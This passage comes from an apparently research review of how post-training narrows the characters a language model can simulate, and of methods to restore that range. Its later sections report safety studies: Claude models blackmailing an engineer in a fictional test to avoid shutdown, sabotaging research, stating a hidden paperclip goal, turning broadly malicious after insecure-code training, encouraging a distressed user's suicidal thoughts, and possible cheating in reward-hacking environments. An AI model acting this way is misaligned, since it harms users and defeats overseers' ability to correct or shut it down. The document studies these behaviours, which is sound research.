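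They also found features that seem to separate speaking as a character from describing or imitating one. One of these was active in only 4 percent of the assistant's samples but in nearly all those of the janitor, the robot and the dog. It was active in 45 percent of the samples for the teacher, whose style was closest to the assistant's. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model sounded like an assistant trying to play someone. These results fit what Lu and colleagues found with lawyers and researchers, and suggest that helpful professionals are especially likely to turn back into the assistant.

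These results support Grief-Albert and colleagues' suggestion that a post-trained model plays other people through the assistant character. They also suggest that leakage varies in strength, since story characters mostly lack the assistant's features. That could help explain why *CLASH* found models easier to steer when it described a character in the third person.

Steering results can be misleading because almost any strong intervention changes what a model writes. At layer 9, 36 of 50 random directions also had a consistent effect. But no random direction at any layer produced the assistant character, which makes the main finding more convincing. The researchers also reproduced their central claims in Llama 3.1 8B.

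The difference between role-play and stories is hard to interpret from the counts alone. A role-played character was replying to an upset user, while a story character had no user to comfort, so the feature for validating the user's emotions was less likely to be active in stories. The feature for Gemma's identity is better evidence, because playing a janitor does not require representing a Google language model. Danilov and colleagues also did not test a base model. A real teacher would often comfort an upset student, so a base model simulating one might activate some of the same features. Running the experiment on the base version of Gemma 3 would show how much of the overlap comes from post-training.

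## Attempts to restore or preserve the range

If a post-trained model still contains its old characters, researchers should be able to bring some of them back without showing it new examples. Changing the sampling method or what the prompt asks for doesn't change the weights, so a character that reappears this way must have survived post-training. Results from further training are harder to interpret because the model may be relearning the character.

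### Raising the temperature

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature. At temperature *T*, a program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose we could apply temperature to whole voices. In the earlier worked example, reward training left the blunt, warm and formal voices with 3, 92 and 4 percent of the answers. A temperature of 4 would change these shares to 23, 53 and 24 percent. The blunt voice would still be far below the 60 percent it had before training, and slightly behind the formal voice, which started at 10 percent. Temperature flattens a distribution without changing the order of the options, so no setting could make the blunt voice the most common again.

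For the same reason, adjusting the temperature can't correct the cases Binz and colleagues found where a post-trained model's most likely choice had moved away from what people do.

Temperature acts on tokens, so raising it also makes senseless tokens more likely. Suppose a model gives 99.9 percent of the probability to one sensible token and divides the remaining 0.1 percent evenly among 100,000 senseless ones. At a temperature of 1.5, the senseless tokens together get 32 percent, and at 2 they get 91 percent. Real distributions are less tidy, but even a small chance of a bad token at each step matters in a long text, because one bad token can spoil everything after it. When Lanchantin and colleagues raised the temperature of the Llama assistant that kept inventing people named Astrid, its output quality fell sharply.

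Drawing more samples at an ordinary temperature doesn't necessarily help either. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a program that checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, coloured every graph at one difficulty level correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but two attempts at the same graph gave the same colouring 95 percent of the time. On programming problems with several hundred acceptable results, 512 attempts per problem produced between one and four of them.

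A higher temperature produced more solutions in some cases, but sometimes reduced accuracy. Combining two models' answers also covered more solutions than either model did alone. The tests used puzzles rather than characters, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how varied the base model's solutions were. Still, the results show that an option can be so rare in a finished assistant that repeated sampling alone won't find it.

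### Asking for several answers at once

Post-trained models are often better at stating how opinions are distributed than at simulating that distribution. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes advantage of this. For example, the user asks for several jokes with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke 100 times. A program can then pick from the list according to those probabilities.

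Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the sameness to human judges, who tend to prefer the more typical of two equally correct answers. Even a reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would therefore favour typical text. The typical answer to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, but the typical answer to a request for five is a list of different jokes.

The method is meant for post-trained models because it depends on following an instruction. It changes no weights, so any variety it brings out was still in the model after post-training. But one speaker, usually the assistant, writes the whole list, so five opinions could differ in content and still have the same voice. The method is therefore better evidence that a range of ideas remains after post-training than that a range of characters does.

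Adding randomness through the prompt doesn't always make a model's answers more varied. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a training method for more varied answers, reports that Qwen3-8B gave 18 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue. With String Seed of Thought, a prompting method that uses random strings as a source of variety, it gave 16. This comparison covers only one prompt.

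### Life stories and samples of dialogue

A prompt can also give more detail about the speaker than the demographic facts that hardly helped in Psych-201. Moon and colleagues used long life stories, but only with base models, so their results don't show whether a life story would restore an assistant's ability to simulate a character.

In their Reddit experiment, Kang and colleagues gave the model a thread that included earlier comments by the person whose reply it had to write. In one thread about a video game, that person mostly skips capital letters, misspells words and admits to dying often "because i suck". The base version of Mistral-Small-24B wrote "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better", which matches the person's spelling and mood even though the prompt didn't describe them.

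In this method, a researcher can ask the simulated person's age or job after the earlier text has narrowed down the speaker. Kang and colleagues also advise asking what the person has just done instead of what they will do, because people's stated plans often differ from their later actions and the training text reflects this. They give no experimental results for that advice.

Post-trained models that received the same threads still predicted the real replies less well than their base versions did, and they wrote fewer distinct replies. A sample of someone's dialogue therefore doesn't undo the narrowing, at least when an instruction in the assistant's chat format surrounds it. The experiment doesn't show how much the samples helped, because every model had them. Running it again without the person's earlier comments would measure that for both kinds of model.

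### Letting the base model write

Another option is to stop asking the assistant to write as other people. In what Kang and colleagues call a tandem model, the base model writes and the post-trained model only chooses:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u \in \{u_1, \dots, u_N\}} s(u, c), \qquad u_i \sim p_{\text{base}}(u \mid c)$$

The base model writes *N* candidate replies to the context *c*. The post-trained model judges how well each candidate fits (the score *s* in the formula). It returns the best one unedited, because any edits would reintroduce its own style.

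Kang and colleagues tried two ways of having the post-trained model choose among the candidates. In the first, the model writes a plan of what the speaker believes, wants and intends, then scores the candidates. In the second, it goes down the list and takes the first candidate that meets every criterion in a rubric.

The table gives results for casual conversation (Reddit) and for conversations with a goal (MultiWOZ). A higher MAUVE score means the replies as a set are more like human replies. The last row is a control in which the post-trained model both writes the candidates and chooses among them.

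| Writer | Chooser | Reddit: MAUVE | Reddit: distinct replies out of 8 | MultiWOZ: MAUVE | MultiWOZ: distinct replies out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B base | none | 0.97 | 6.2 | 0.67 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-24B base | Qwen3-14B | 0.93 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-14B base | none | 0.96 | 6.3 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B base | Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 5.6 | 0.40 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 0.78 | 3.3 | 0.51 | 2.3 |
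| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 2.1 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that tandem models are the best overall in accuracy and diversity, but their results only partly support this. Choosing reduced the number of distinct replies by 10 to 22 percent in every pairing and collection they tested. The tandem had a higher MAUVE score than its base model alone in four of nine cases and a lower score in the other five. The clearest success was the Mistral pairing on MultiWOZ. Its replies were also closer to people's in function, such as requesting or thanking, with a distance of 0.28 over three turns, compared with 0.33 for the Mistral base model alone. The other pairing did much worse on MultiWOZ than its base model, and the results don't explain why.

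The control row is the most useful for judging whether the range survives post-training. When the post-trained model generated several candidates and chose carefully among them, its replies became slightly less varied. This procedure should have helped if the model still produced a wide range of speakers and merely picked the wrong ones. The tandem gets its range from the base model's weights, so it recovers none from the post-trained model. It does suggest that the post-trained model can still recognize a plausible human reply that it would rarely write.

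The method also has practical drawbacks, since it needs a public base model and several generations for each reply. Kang and colleagues designed it partly to stop base models from drifting from a speaker's intentions over a long conversation, but they tested only one turn at a time, so that benefit is unproven. They are also exploring a version for simulating people who know less than the model does. The chooser would estimate the probability that such a person knows a given fact and let the base model use the fact with that probability.

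### Training on human data

Post-training reduces human likeness partly because its data come from assistants and its rewards favour correct or agreeable answers. Training on records of what people did should have the opposite effect. Centaur, a language model trained on transcripts from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201, is good evidence that it can. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's behaviour in experiments outside its training data better than the model it started from, with an average *d* of 0.28.

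This gain is about twice the average loss from instruction tuning or reasoning training, but its standard error of 0.10 implies a range of roughly 0.08 to 0.48. The result shows that further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. It provides little evidence about whether the original range survives latently after post-training, because a model that improves on its starting point has learned something new.

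Sorensen and colleagues proposed a training method called Spectrum Tuning alongside their test of steerability. They gathered more than 90 tasks in which the right answer varies, from individual people's preferences to draws of random numbers, and trained models to match the distribution implied by a description and a few examples. On datasets left out of the training, the resulting models often did better than both the base models and the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Spectrum Tuning teaches models to rely on the examples in the prompt, a general skill that is closer to what simulating many people requires than knowledge of any one group.

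*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* starts from models that are already post-trained and asks how much human data it takes to correct their variety. It measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If 70 percent of a group agree with a statement and 30 percent disagree, *C* is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that splits 95 to 5 has a *C* of 0.905. The ratio of the model's *C* to the group's is 1.56. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as the group's, and a higher ratio means they vary too little.

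The researchers fine-tuned two Gemma and two Qwen models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each, on answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt named a demographic group and asked a question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth's was close to 1. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys.

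A little training could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to that level, first rose to a ratio of 2.2 on the General Social Survey and came back down only with more data. When the researchers repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, both Qwen models started out too varied and both Gemma models not varied enough, and training moved all four towards the human level. SFT therefore doesn't inherently narrow a model, and its effect depends on the data and how much of it there is.

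A theorem in the paper explains why enough data must work:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Here *p* is the human distribution and *q* is the model's. As SFT brings the model closer to the human answers, the divergence on the right shrinks, and the difference in variety has to shrink with it. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model that splits 30 to 70 where people split 70 to 30 has the right collision probability but the wrong majority. A ratio of 1 is therefore necessary for a good simulation but far from sufficient.

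Three thousand examples is not much data for dozens or hundreds of questions, so training may only have taught the models to express a distribution of opinions they had already encoded. Other post-trained models can estimate such distributions when prompted, which makes this explanation more plausible. But the models may also have learned the common answers directly from the examples. The researchers tested the models on respondents held out of training, which is an easier test than new questions would be.

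Learning speed could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could take a character that a base model plays well, train the post-trained version on a few examples of that character, and test whether it relearns the character faster than it learns an equally complex one that is new to both models. Faster relearning would be evidence that some of the ability to play the character had survived post-training. Recognition tuning restored the untrained side of a value after few updates, which also suggests survival, but that work had no such comparison.

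### Rewarding variety

The remaining methods change the training that causes the narrowing. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), developed by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which pairs of answers DPO learns from. It samples a pool of answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and sets aside a group of good answers and a group of bad ones. It then trains the model to prefer the most unusual good answer over the most common bad one, whereas ordinary DPO would use the best and worst answers in the pool. A setting determines how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good.

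When the task was to invent random people, every correctly formatted answer was equally good, so DivPO favoured rare answers over common ones. The researchers generated 10,000 people with each model, then divided the number of different names, cities and jobs by the number of correctly formatted answers. The average of the three shares was 24 percent for the original Llama assistant, 9 percent after DPO on the model's own fresh answers, and 54 percent after DivPO on such answers. A reward model gave the original and DivPO answers the same quality rating. The real increase was larger, because fewer than half of the original assistant's answers were correctly formatted, and smaller samples contain fewer repeats.

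The trade-off between variety and quality was larger for stories. The models chose five keywords for each title, and the original assistant then wrote a paragraph from them. With DivPO's most permissive setting, the stories contained 30 percent more distinct words than with DPO, but their quality score was 7 percent lower. With a stricter setting, they contained 4 percent more distinct words and their quality score was less than 1 percent lower.

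Greater variety doesn't necessarily make simulated characters more like real people. DivPO tries to make good answers about equally likely, but some real names and jobs are far more common than others, and Lanchantin and colleagues didn't compare their invented people with a real population. They also started from a finished assistant and didn't compare the results with a base model, so by rewarding rarity, DivPO may have restored voices lost in post-training, added ones the base model never had, or done both.

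*Forty Shades of Blue* keeps the usual default and adds variety on request. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of six roles that have only a number, as in "You are role 3". The model answers the same question in each role, and an answer earns a bonus according to how different it is from the most similar of the other five. If *eᵢ* is the embedding of answer *i*, scaled to length 1, the bonus is proportional to

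$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - e_i \cdot e_j}{2}$$

Using the nearest answer prevents a set of five identical answers and one unusual one from scoring well. An answer gets the bonus only if its quality passes a threshold based on the starting model's answers to the same question. The method also penalizes excessive length and switching languages.

After this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 shades of blue in 100 attempts. On open-ended tasks, its semantic variety was 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the best model trained with DivPO. Its average score on seven tests of general ability rose by 10.3 percentage points, so the added variety did not visibly hurt performance on those tests. However, the training also rewarded quality directly, which may explain the rise. Without a role number, the model is meant to answer as an ordinary assistant.

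This is useful evidence that a model can have both a narrow default and a wide range. However, the numbered roles have no content of their own. Training rewards role 3 for differing from the other five, not for resembling anyone, so the resulting voices may not correspond to any kind of person.

Both methods measure variety by words or embeddings, which can miss similarities in openings and emotional arcs. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found such similarities under training of this general kind. It tentatively attributes them to hidden biases in the preference signal, for instance towards a certain kind of opening, which training then exploits and amplifies. If so, a model could use twice as many words and still give every story the same structure. Characters might likewise differ in vocabulary but not in temperament, because vocabulary is easier to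 vary.

### Rehearsing old answers

Instead of rewarding new variety, training can make the model practise what it could already do. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, do this with a forward-KL term. Writing π₀ for the starting model and π for the model in training,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \pi_0(y) \;-\; \sum_y \pi_0(y) \log \pi(y)$$

The first sum doesn't depend on π. The second, with its minus sign, is the standard SFT loss on answers the starting model wrote. Adding this term to reinforcement learning therefore amounts to mixing in SFT on those answers, which developers can generate once, before training begins.

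Li and colleagues first have the starting model attempt each problem several times. They store a correct answer to each problem it nearly always solves, and train the model to keep reproducing these answers. On the harder problems, they remove the KL penalty and train on reward alone. They tested this on mathematics and database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Models trained with the usual reverse-KL penalty, or with no penalty, could solve only about 85 percent of the problems they had solved before. Rehearsal prevented most of this forgetting. It also outperformed a standard method, both on single attempts and in the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts, so preserving old solutions didn't reduce performance in these tests.

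The earlier caution about forward KL also applies here, because forward KL covers only what is in the data. If the starting model has already been through SFT on another model's answers, rehearsal will preserve that narrower range. To preserve the range of characters, developers would have to sample rehearsal data from the base model, using prompts that call for many kinds of speaker, which nobody did in these studies.

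d'Aliberti and colleagues store solutions that the model finds during training. Whenever it discovers a new correct solution to a problem, one copy goes into a buffer, and the model regularly practises everything there. For a buffer *B*, the added penalty is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{e \in B} \frac{\log \pi(e)}{|e|}$$

where |*e*| is the length of solution *e* in tokens. Each solution has equal weight, whether the model found it once or a thousand times. This breaks the cycle in which a common solution earns more reinforcement and becomes more common still. Without the buffer, a solution that has become rare seldom appears in the samples, and training on fresh samples then has almost no chance to revive it.

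On the smallest model trained, which had half a billion parameters, combining the buffer with a newer reward objective nearly doubled both the effective number of solutions and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, compared with a standard method that used neither. Adding the buffer alone also improved accuracy and variety on average. A KL penalty strong enough to match the buffer's variety lowered accuracy on average, but the penalty did better than the buffer in two kinds of task where the starting model was already varied.

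That exception matters for characters because a base model can already simulate a very wide range of speakers. A penalty that ties the model to its starting point preserves that range, whereas a buffer keeps only the voices that sampling finds. The buffer also ignores how common each voice is, so it would train the model equally on a voice used by one person in a hundred and one used by half the population. It also needs a program that can identify which solution an answer represents, which is simple for a coloured graph but much harder for a personality.

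### Setting the mix of views directly

Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose the mix. For a prompt that people could reasonably answer from several perspectives, let *p(s)* be the share of the model's answers that express perspective *s*, and *q(s)* the share the developer wants. They add a second penalty to the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

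A smaller η ties the model more closely to the target. If *p*ᵣ is the mix that ordinary reward training would produce, the best mix under the new objective is

$$\log p^*(s) = w \log q(s) + (1 - w) \log p_r(s) + \text{constant}$$

The weight *w* is β/(β + η), and the constant makes the shares add up to 1. The result is a compromise between the two mixes. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the answers stay exactly as reward training would have set them.

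We can apply it to the three voices after reward training at a beta of 4. If the target is the reference model's original 60, 30 and 10 percent and η is 1, then *w* is 0.8, and the blunt, warm and formal shares become 42, 47 and 11 percent instead of 3, 92 and 4. The blunt voice's share stays above 38 percent however large beta becomes, whereas under ordinary reward training it would approach zero.

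The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model as a judge to decide which questions involve the chosen value and to place each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 between the value's two poles. A running count of recent answers shows which positions are too rare, and answers at those positions earn extra reward. Empty or incoherent answers get a penalty, to discourage the model being trained from filling gaps with nonsense.

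Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT. In the first, they rewarded answers that favoured competition and success, and set a target distribution for answers about hierarchy, with most of its weight near the two ends of the scale. The model's default probability of giving the rewarded answers rose from 43 to 97 percent, and the divergence of its hierarchy answers from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, they rewarded answers that favoured indulgence and set a target distribution for answers about individualism. The probability of the rewarded answers rose from 82 to 91 percent, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. Many of the questions involved both values, so the reward and the target partly conflicted.

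Reward training thus still worked with the extra penalty, at least in these two cases. The researchers didn't test steerability or general ability in these runs. They also chose the targets themselves rather than measuring what any population thinks, although a developer could use survey results instead.

A more basic limitation is that the practical method pools answers across questions. A model could meet a 50–50 target by giving answers that defer to authority on every question about schools and answers that defy it on every question about offices. Its overall mix would be right, but it would still give only one side of each question. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling on the grounds that an assistant's users care about the mix across many prompts, and that a model needn't vary its answer each time someone repeats a question. But simulating a population requires varied answers to the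 same question, because people often disagree.

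## What the evidence implies for a human-grounded anchor

Losing characters is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a population, but it could also matter for the assistant itself. A human-grounded anchor is whatever keeps a model's behaviour tied to patterns learned from human text while developers train it further. The training that removes other characters might also weaken this tie. But "anchor" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

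### Output, text and character

The output anchor is the KL penalty that keeps a model's output distribution close to its reference model's. The text anchor is continued training on human writing, mixed into post-training. The character anchor is the makeup of the assistant's character. If that character is built from kinds of people described in the pretraining text, people can understand and predict the assistant much as they would a person.

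Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, recommend the output and text anchors for the same purpose. They hope that a model trained by RLHF still predicts text, under a condition such as "the speaker is very helpful", but fear that it could instead become an agent that pursues reward by whatever means work. They consider the first outcome plausible but uncertain, and suggest that a KL penalty or some pretraining interspersed with RLHF would force the model to remain capable of general prediction.

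Stopping training early can replace an explicit penalty in the objective. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments in which an explicit penalty was no better at achieving what the developers really wanted than stopping once the model had moved a certain distance. A recipe without a KL penalty may therefore still have an output anchor if training stops early, but a long run without a penalty has no such anchor.

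### How the anchors come apart

An output anchor limits how far a model moves, regardless of direction. A developer who watches only the average KL divergence can miss a dangerous change and worry about a harmless one. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 gives a model the chance to blackmail someone, and training raises the probability that it does so from 1 to 99 percent. The KL divergence on that prompt is about 4.5, but if nothing else changes, the average over all prompts is only 0.00045. Now suppose training instead makes the model open every answer with a stock phrase it previously used a tenth of the time. The KL divergence is then log 10, or 2.3, on every prompt, so the average is about 5,000 times as large as in the blackmail case.

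A strong tie to human text can itself cause a model to misbehave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Most of the safety training at the time was ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses. They concluded that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do next. The model was still drawing on human writing, in this case science fiction about dangerous machines. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

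A model can also keep its whole range of characters while reward determines how it uses them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so no character lies, but the system as a whole deceives the user. Tests of whether Alice and Bob are believable people would not detect this deception.

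The opposite case is a narrow model with a very human assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver goods in person in a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such slips to the model's use of human speakers when it simulates the assistant. The slips are mistakes, but they suggest that an assistant with one usual voice can still depend heavily on human text.

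### From fewer voices to a less human one

The argument that erosion weakens the anchor has four steps:

1. Post-training makes fewer voices appear.
2. Fewer appear because the model has lost some of what it knew about people.
3. The assistant depends on the same knowledge, so its own voice becomes less human.
4. Heavier post-training will take this further.

The evidence that post-training narrows a model's default output is strong, at least for the usual combination of SFT and preference training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model kept 93 percent of the variety, so post-training doesn't necessarily have this effect. The evidence that post-training removes knowledge is much weaker. Post-trained models predict people's responses slightly less well and follow examples of a person less closely, but they can still estimate how opinions divide, and most of the features and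 trait directions that researchers have examined survive.

The crucial inference is from fewer voices to a less human voice, and narrowing alone doesn't justify it. A person is no less human for having only one usual voice. Post-training can narrow the range entirely by changing which speakers the model selects, without changing how it simulates each one.

Reward can also change the surviving voice directly. Suppose 2 percent of the reference model's warm answers contain heavy flattery, and judges give those answers 1 extra point of reward. At a beta of 4, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 55, so 53 percent of warm answers now contain it. A warm person might write any one of these answers, but hardly any warm person writes that way half the time. The surviving voice has become less human, and would have done so even if the blunt and formal voices had kept their full shares.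 Reward can therefore both reduce the number of voices and make the surviving one less human, without either change causing the other.

Narrowing itself could do the damage if it removed much of the model's understanding of people. A model needs a detailed understanding of people to predict text by everyone, but it may need much less to produce one helpful speaker. Hubinger and colleagues describe how training might start with a faithful prediction of a helpful agent, then remove everything except the part that works out how to reach a goal. The result would still sound helpful, but little of the person would remain. They offer this as a possibility and report no experiment. The comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version found almost no base-only features, which is some evidence that ordinary post-training doesn't do this to a small model.

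Hubinger and colleagues also treat mode collapse as a possible sign that real models depart from ideal training in other, more dangerous ways. Under ideal training with a KL penalty, a model shouldn't settle on one good answer and neglect others that are equally good, as real models do. The inference is reasonable, but only for some kinds of narrowing, because GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the ideal model also becomes very narrow when rewards differ even slightly. A drift from one voice to another that earns the same reward is therefore a warning sign of this kind, but a shift from blunt answers to better-rewarded warm ones is not.

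An assistant can also be unlike a human without having lost any of its range. Human text contains many characters who aren't human, and the assistant draws on these too. Marks and colleagues report that features for chatbots and video-game characters are often active when a model answers as the assistant. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that its goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They think post-training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged this goal.

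Some departures from human character are deliberate. Developers may want an assistant to be comfortable with being switched off, to manage without lasting memories and to cooperate with many copies of itself, and few people or fictional characters are like this. Marks and colleagues recommend adding such characters to the training data. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why, is partly an attempt to create such a character. An assistant that accepts shutdown calmly would be less like most humans and probably safer, so distance from the average person is a poor measure of how well the character anchor works.

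The argument therefore gives a reason to check the assistant's own behaviour, but tracking how many voices the model can simulate doesn't show whether the assistant has become less human.

### What heavier reinforcement learning might do

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why assistants have stayed close to human characters so far. One is the common view that post-training mostly elicits abilities the model already had. The other is that simulating a character is an easy way to satisfy the usual training objectives. Pretraining has already given the model a flexible ability to simulate people who pursue goals, and nearly all the behaviour developers reward is behaviour a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. Training tends to adapt what is already there, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

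They expect the view that post-training elicits abilities a model already has to become less accurate as post-training grows. The evidence is already mixed. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, which suggests that training adds little that is new. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human examples, since networks starting from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person.

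The tendency to reuse characters may last longer, and it should fail first on tasks that no human character fits. As examples of such tasks, Marks and colleagues suggest reading industrial sensors or genomic data, or directly running equipment in hundreds of scattered factories. Ordinary coding and office work is much closer to what people do and write about. New pretraining data also contain a lot of text about earlier assistants, so later models may inherit a ready-made assistant character only indirectly based on humans.

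Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues didn't find that their theory had become a worse guide to how assistants behave. This is some evidence for the theory, because they work with these models every day and had said what would count against it. But they describe the finding as an intuitive impression, they are judging their own theory, and the finding covers only one year.

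Kutasov and colleagues provide more direct evidence on whether a character survives further training. To reduce blackmail and sabotage, they first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests. Misconduct on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also had the assistant reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, reduced misconduct just as much. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broad audit of behaviour unlike the training data.

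In a separate experiment, they trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, then gave it a little ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. This is good evidence that describing a character can affect conduct in situations the description never mentions, as the persona selection model predicts. The experiment also makes the anchors harder to tell apart, because the documents look like pretraining text but language models wrote them, so they strengthen the assistant character without adding any human writing.

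The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models trained on the documents still did better than the others. However, the model was from Anthropic's small Haiku class, and the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. A harder test would reward only success at coding or business tasks, where a less scrupulous character might score better. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

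Later experience at the same company was less encouraging. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May experiments, which also included training that fixed behaviour on a test and little else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can build a character that carries over to new situations, but can't yet be confident that they have.

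### A firm character and a wide repertoire

Lu and colleagues argue that developers need to build a good assistant character and keep the model in that character. They think the second task needs more work, because post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region of their map of characters. In one conversation, a simulated user in emotional distress gradually drew Llama 3.3 70B away from the assistant character, until the model encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

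Their remedy is activation capping, which measures the normal range of the model's activity along the Assistant Axis and resets any activity outside that range to the nearest limit. This made harmful and bizarre responses less common, including when users tried to get round safety training by assigning the model a role, and it didn't reduce the model's capabilities. But it also restricts the movement that helped models take on other roles fully, so it probably makes them worse at playing characters very unlike the assistant. A developer could lift the cap whenever a user asks for a role, but then anyone could remove it by asking for one.

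The conflict arises because a wide repertoire includes dangerous characters. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and its outputs then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled this kind of change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The training had made an existing kind of character more likely. A model that could not simulate such characters might be harder to corrupt in this way, but it would also be worse at writing novels, recognizing manipulation or predicting what a dishonest customer will do.

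This problem has a partial solution. A model trained on the same insecure code doesn't become broadly malicious if the training prompt openly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. An assistant might likewise keep its own character while writing convincing villains, as a novelist does. The study of role-play in Gemma offers some support, because characters in stories mostly lacked the assistant's features, while role-played characters often had them. Telling a villain's story may therefore be safer and more faithful than speaking as the villain, though nobody has tested safety and faithfulness together.

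Hubinger and colleagues go further and suggest that mode collapse might be desirable. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving low probability to what people write, but penalizes it much less for giving probability to text that nobody would write. A base model therefore gives some probability to continuations unlike anything a human would say, which is dangerous for anyone relying on it to predict humans. Some evidence for this comes from Kang and colleagues' experiment, in which most base models' replies were less predictable to the models themselves than real people's replies were. That evidence supports removing incoherent text, but mode collapse also removes minority opinions and curt replies that real people do write, which introduces another error into predictions of humans.

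Pluralists such as Sorensen and colleagues want to protect steerability so that models can serve people with different values. Much of this steerability is compatible with a firm assistant, because a user who wants an email in their own style doesn't need the model to simulate a murderer. However, it is hard to decide which characters to exclude, because a model that avoids all unpleasant characters will leave out many ordinary people.

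Keeping a base model for simulation, as Kang and colleagues recommend, removes much of the conflict. Developers could then anchor the assistant's character as firmly as they liked, because the base model would supply the range of characters. This seems best for research on populations, but it doesn't help a user who wants the assistant itself to argue the other side. The base model has also had no safety training, so it would need its own controls. Using a separate model would also hide any decline in the assistant's knowledge of people, because the simulations wouldn't depend on it.

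### What to measure at each checkpoint

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and could use them to track each anchor separately. The tests below combine methods from the studies above with some that nobody has tried in this form.

| Anchor | Measurement | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Output | KL divergence from the base model on each of a fixed set of prompts | The largest values grow on prompts about values or actions |
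| Output | Relative frequency of voices that earn equal reward | The proportions drift away from the reference model's |
| Text | Loss on new human writing, without the chat format, for each kind of writer | Loss rises for some writers even after a temperature correction |
| Text | The coin toss, with two harmless tasks | The coin favours the task the assistant prefers |
| Character | People's forecasts of what the assistant will do in new agentic tasks, based on its known character | The forecasts become less accurate |
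| Character | Behaviour under the assistant's own name and under other names | The gap widens |
| Character | Trait directions taken from the base model | They no longer predict or change the assistant's behaviour |

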